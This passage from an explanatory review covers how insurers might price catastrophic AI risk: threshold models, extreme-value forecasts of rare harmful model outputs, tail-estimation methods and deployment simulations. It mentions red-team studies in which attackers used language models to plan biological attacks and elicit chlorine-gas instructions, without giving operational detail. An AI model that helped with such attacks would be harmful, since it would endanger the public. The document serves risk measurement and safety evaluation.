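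Detailed scenarios are also hard for underwriters to price. A bomb going off at one particular corner at 11 a.m. is almost impossible, so underwriters have to price the whole class of events that the scenario represents. If several scenarios represent overlapping classes, adding up their costs counts the same risk more than once.

Waiting for events would correct the estimates very slowly. If a catastrophe happens once in 200 years on average, there is a 95% chance that ten years will pass without one. Experiments can test parts of a scenario sooner. Carpenter and colleagues cite a 2024 RAND study in which teams playing attackers planned biological attacks, and using a language model made little difference to their success. AI models have improved greatly since then, so underwriters would need to repeat such tests often.

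### A threshold model

Lookalike distributions simply assume that extreme failures have a heavy tail. In another paper, Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, looks for a mechanism that could produce one. An AI system is safe while a control parameter c stays below a critical value c*. The parameter might be the amount of computing power in use, the system's autonomy or the intensity of attacks on it. Above c*, the system jumps to a harmful state, and the loss Y grows in proportion to (c − c*)^k. The exponent k depends on the type of instability and on how much damage the new state causes. With C as a constant, this gives:

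P(Y > y) ≈ P(c > c* + C · y^(1/k))

The tail of the losses therefore depends on the distribution of c:

- If c has an upper limit, so does the loss.
- If c has an exponential tail, the losses can have a heavier tail than that, but not a power law.
- If c follows a power law with exponent b, the losses follow one with exponent b/k.

Perrier gets a generalized Pareto tail by assuming that c can grow without limit and has a suitable tail. Crossing a threshold doesn't produce a power law by itself in this formula.

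The paper's main theorem appears to give a stronger result, but it is inconsistent with this formula. In the theorem, the distance above c* needed to cause a loss of y shrinks to zero as y grows, while in the formula it increases. If it shrank to zero, every crossing of c* would cause an infinite loss.

Perrier does not fit the model to any data. To test it, researchers would have to find a real quantity that behaves like c and measure losses on both sides of the threshold. They could do this safely only in small or simulated systems.

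### Forecasting rare outputs

Tests of AI models can provide far more data than incidents do, because researchers can run thousands of them. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use extreme value theory to predict from a small test what a model will do when many more people use it:

1. For each test query, estimate the chance p that the model gives a harmful response.
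2. Convert p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p and has no upper limit.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of queries scoring higher.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, and convert the score back to a probability. This is the forecast for the riskiest of n queries.

The line implies that −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries rises tenfold. For example, if p is 0.1% for the riskiest query in 100 and 0.5% for the riskiest in 1,000, the forecast for the riskiest in 100,000 is 4.4%.

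When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, the average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50, with the worst misses mainly where the probabilities were tiny. A lognormal's average error was a factor of about 250. The method assumes that people will send the same kinds of queries after release as in the test, but attackers who adapt to the model will not.

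*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a way to estimate how often a model produces rare harmful outputs. Researchers make a deliberately unsafe version of the model, collect its harmful outputs and reweight them to estimate how often the original would produce them. The method can estimate probabilities near 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, while 500 samples from the original model would have only about a 5% chance of including even one output that rare.

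In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) instead raise the severity threshold in stages and generate new prompts similar to those that passed the last stage. If three stages each keep the worst tenth and 40% of the final group exceed the target, the probability is 0.1³ × 0.4, or 0.04%. They applied this method to excessively long answers from 12 models and repetitive answers from ten of them. The probabilities apply to artificial prompts, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading them as rates in real use.

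All these methods need examples of the bad behavior, or at least prompts that come close to causing it. The Alignment Research Center's earlier proposal, *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, aims to do without them by studying the model's internal workings. Suppose a catastrophic output requires 20 internal features to be active together, and each is active 1% of the time. If the features are independent, the probability is 10^(−40). If they tend to occur together, it could be as high as 1%, so the estimate depends on how the features are related. When the proposal appeared, the center's methods had not yet outperformed existing methods that reweight samples.

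OpenAI estimates how often a new model will show particular behaviors in real use by replaying past conversations with it before release. The median error was a factor of 1.5, and the method clearly beat simpler ones for behaviors whose rates changed substantially. But nobody knows before release which rates will change. Across all 20 behaviors in the main test, the method was no better on average than assuming the previous model's rates would continue, according to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). The method also can't measure behaviors rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages a day, a behavior just below that limit would occur almost 5,000 times a day.

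### From a bad output to a loss

Even a perfect forecast of bad outputs would not be a forecast of losses. An expected yearly loss has four parts:

expected loss = outputs per year × chance that an output is bad × chance that a bad output causes harm × average loss when it does

The tests estimate only the second part. Among other harmful outputs, Jones and colleagues tested for an explanation of how to make chlorine gas from household products, which is easy to find elsewhere and may rarely change what anyone does. A plausible mistake in widely used software might pass every safety test and cost billions. The probabilities in these tests also can't exceed 1, while losses may have no practical limit, so a well-behaved tail in the probabilities doesn't imply one in the losses.

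Trout and colleagues nevertheless want insurers to use test results when setting prices. The length of tasks agents can complete doubles about every four months, so claims from two years ago involve systems that could handle only tasks about one sixty-fourth as long. To learn how test results relate to losses, insurers would need records that match each system's test results to its later claims. Within a few years, such records could help insurers price common losses more accurately, but they would include few or no catastrophes.
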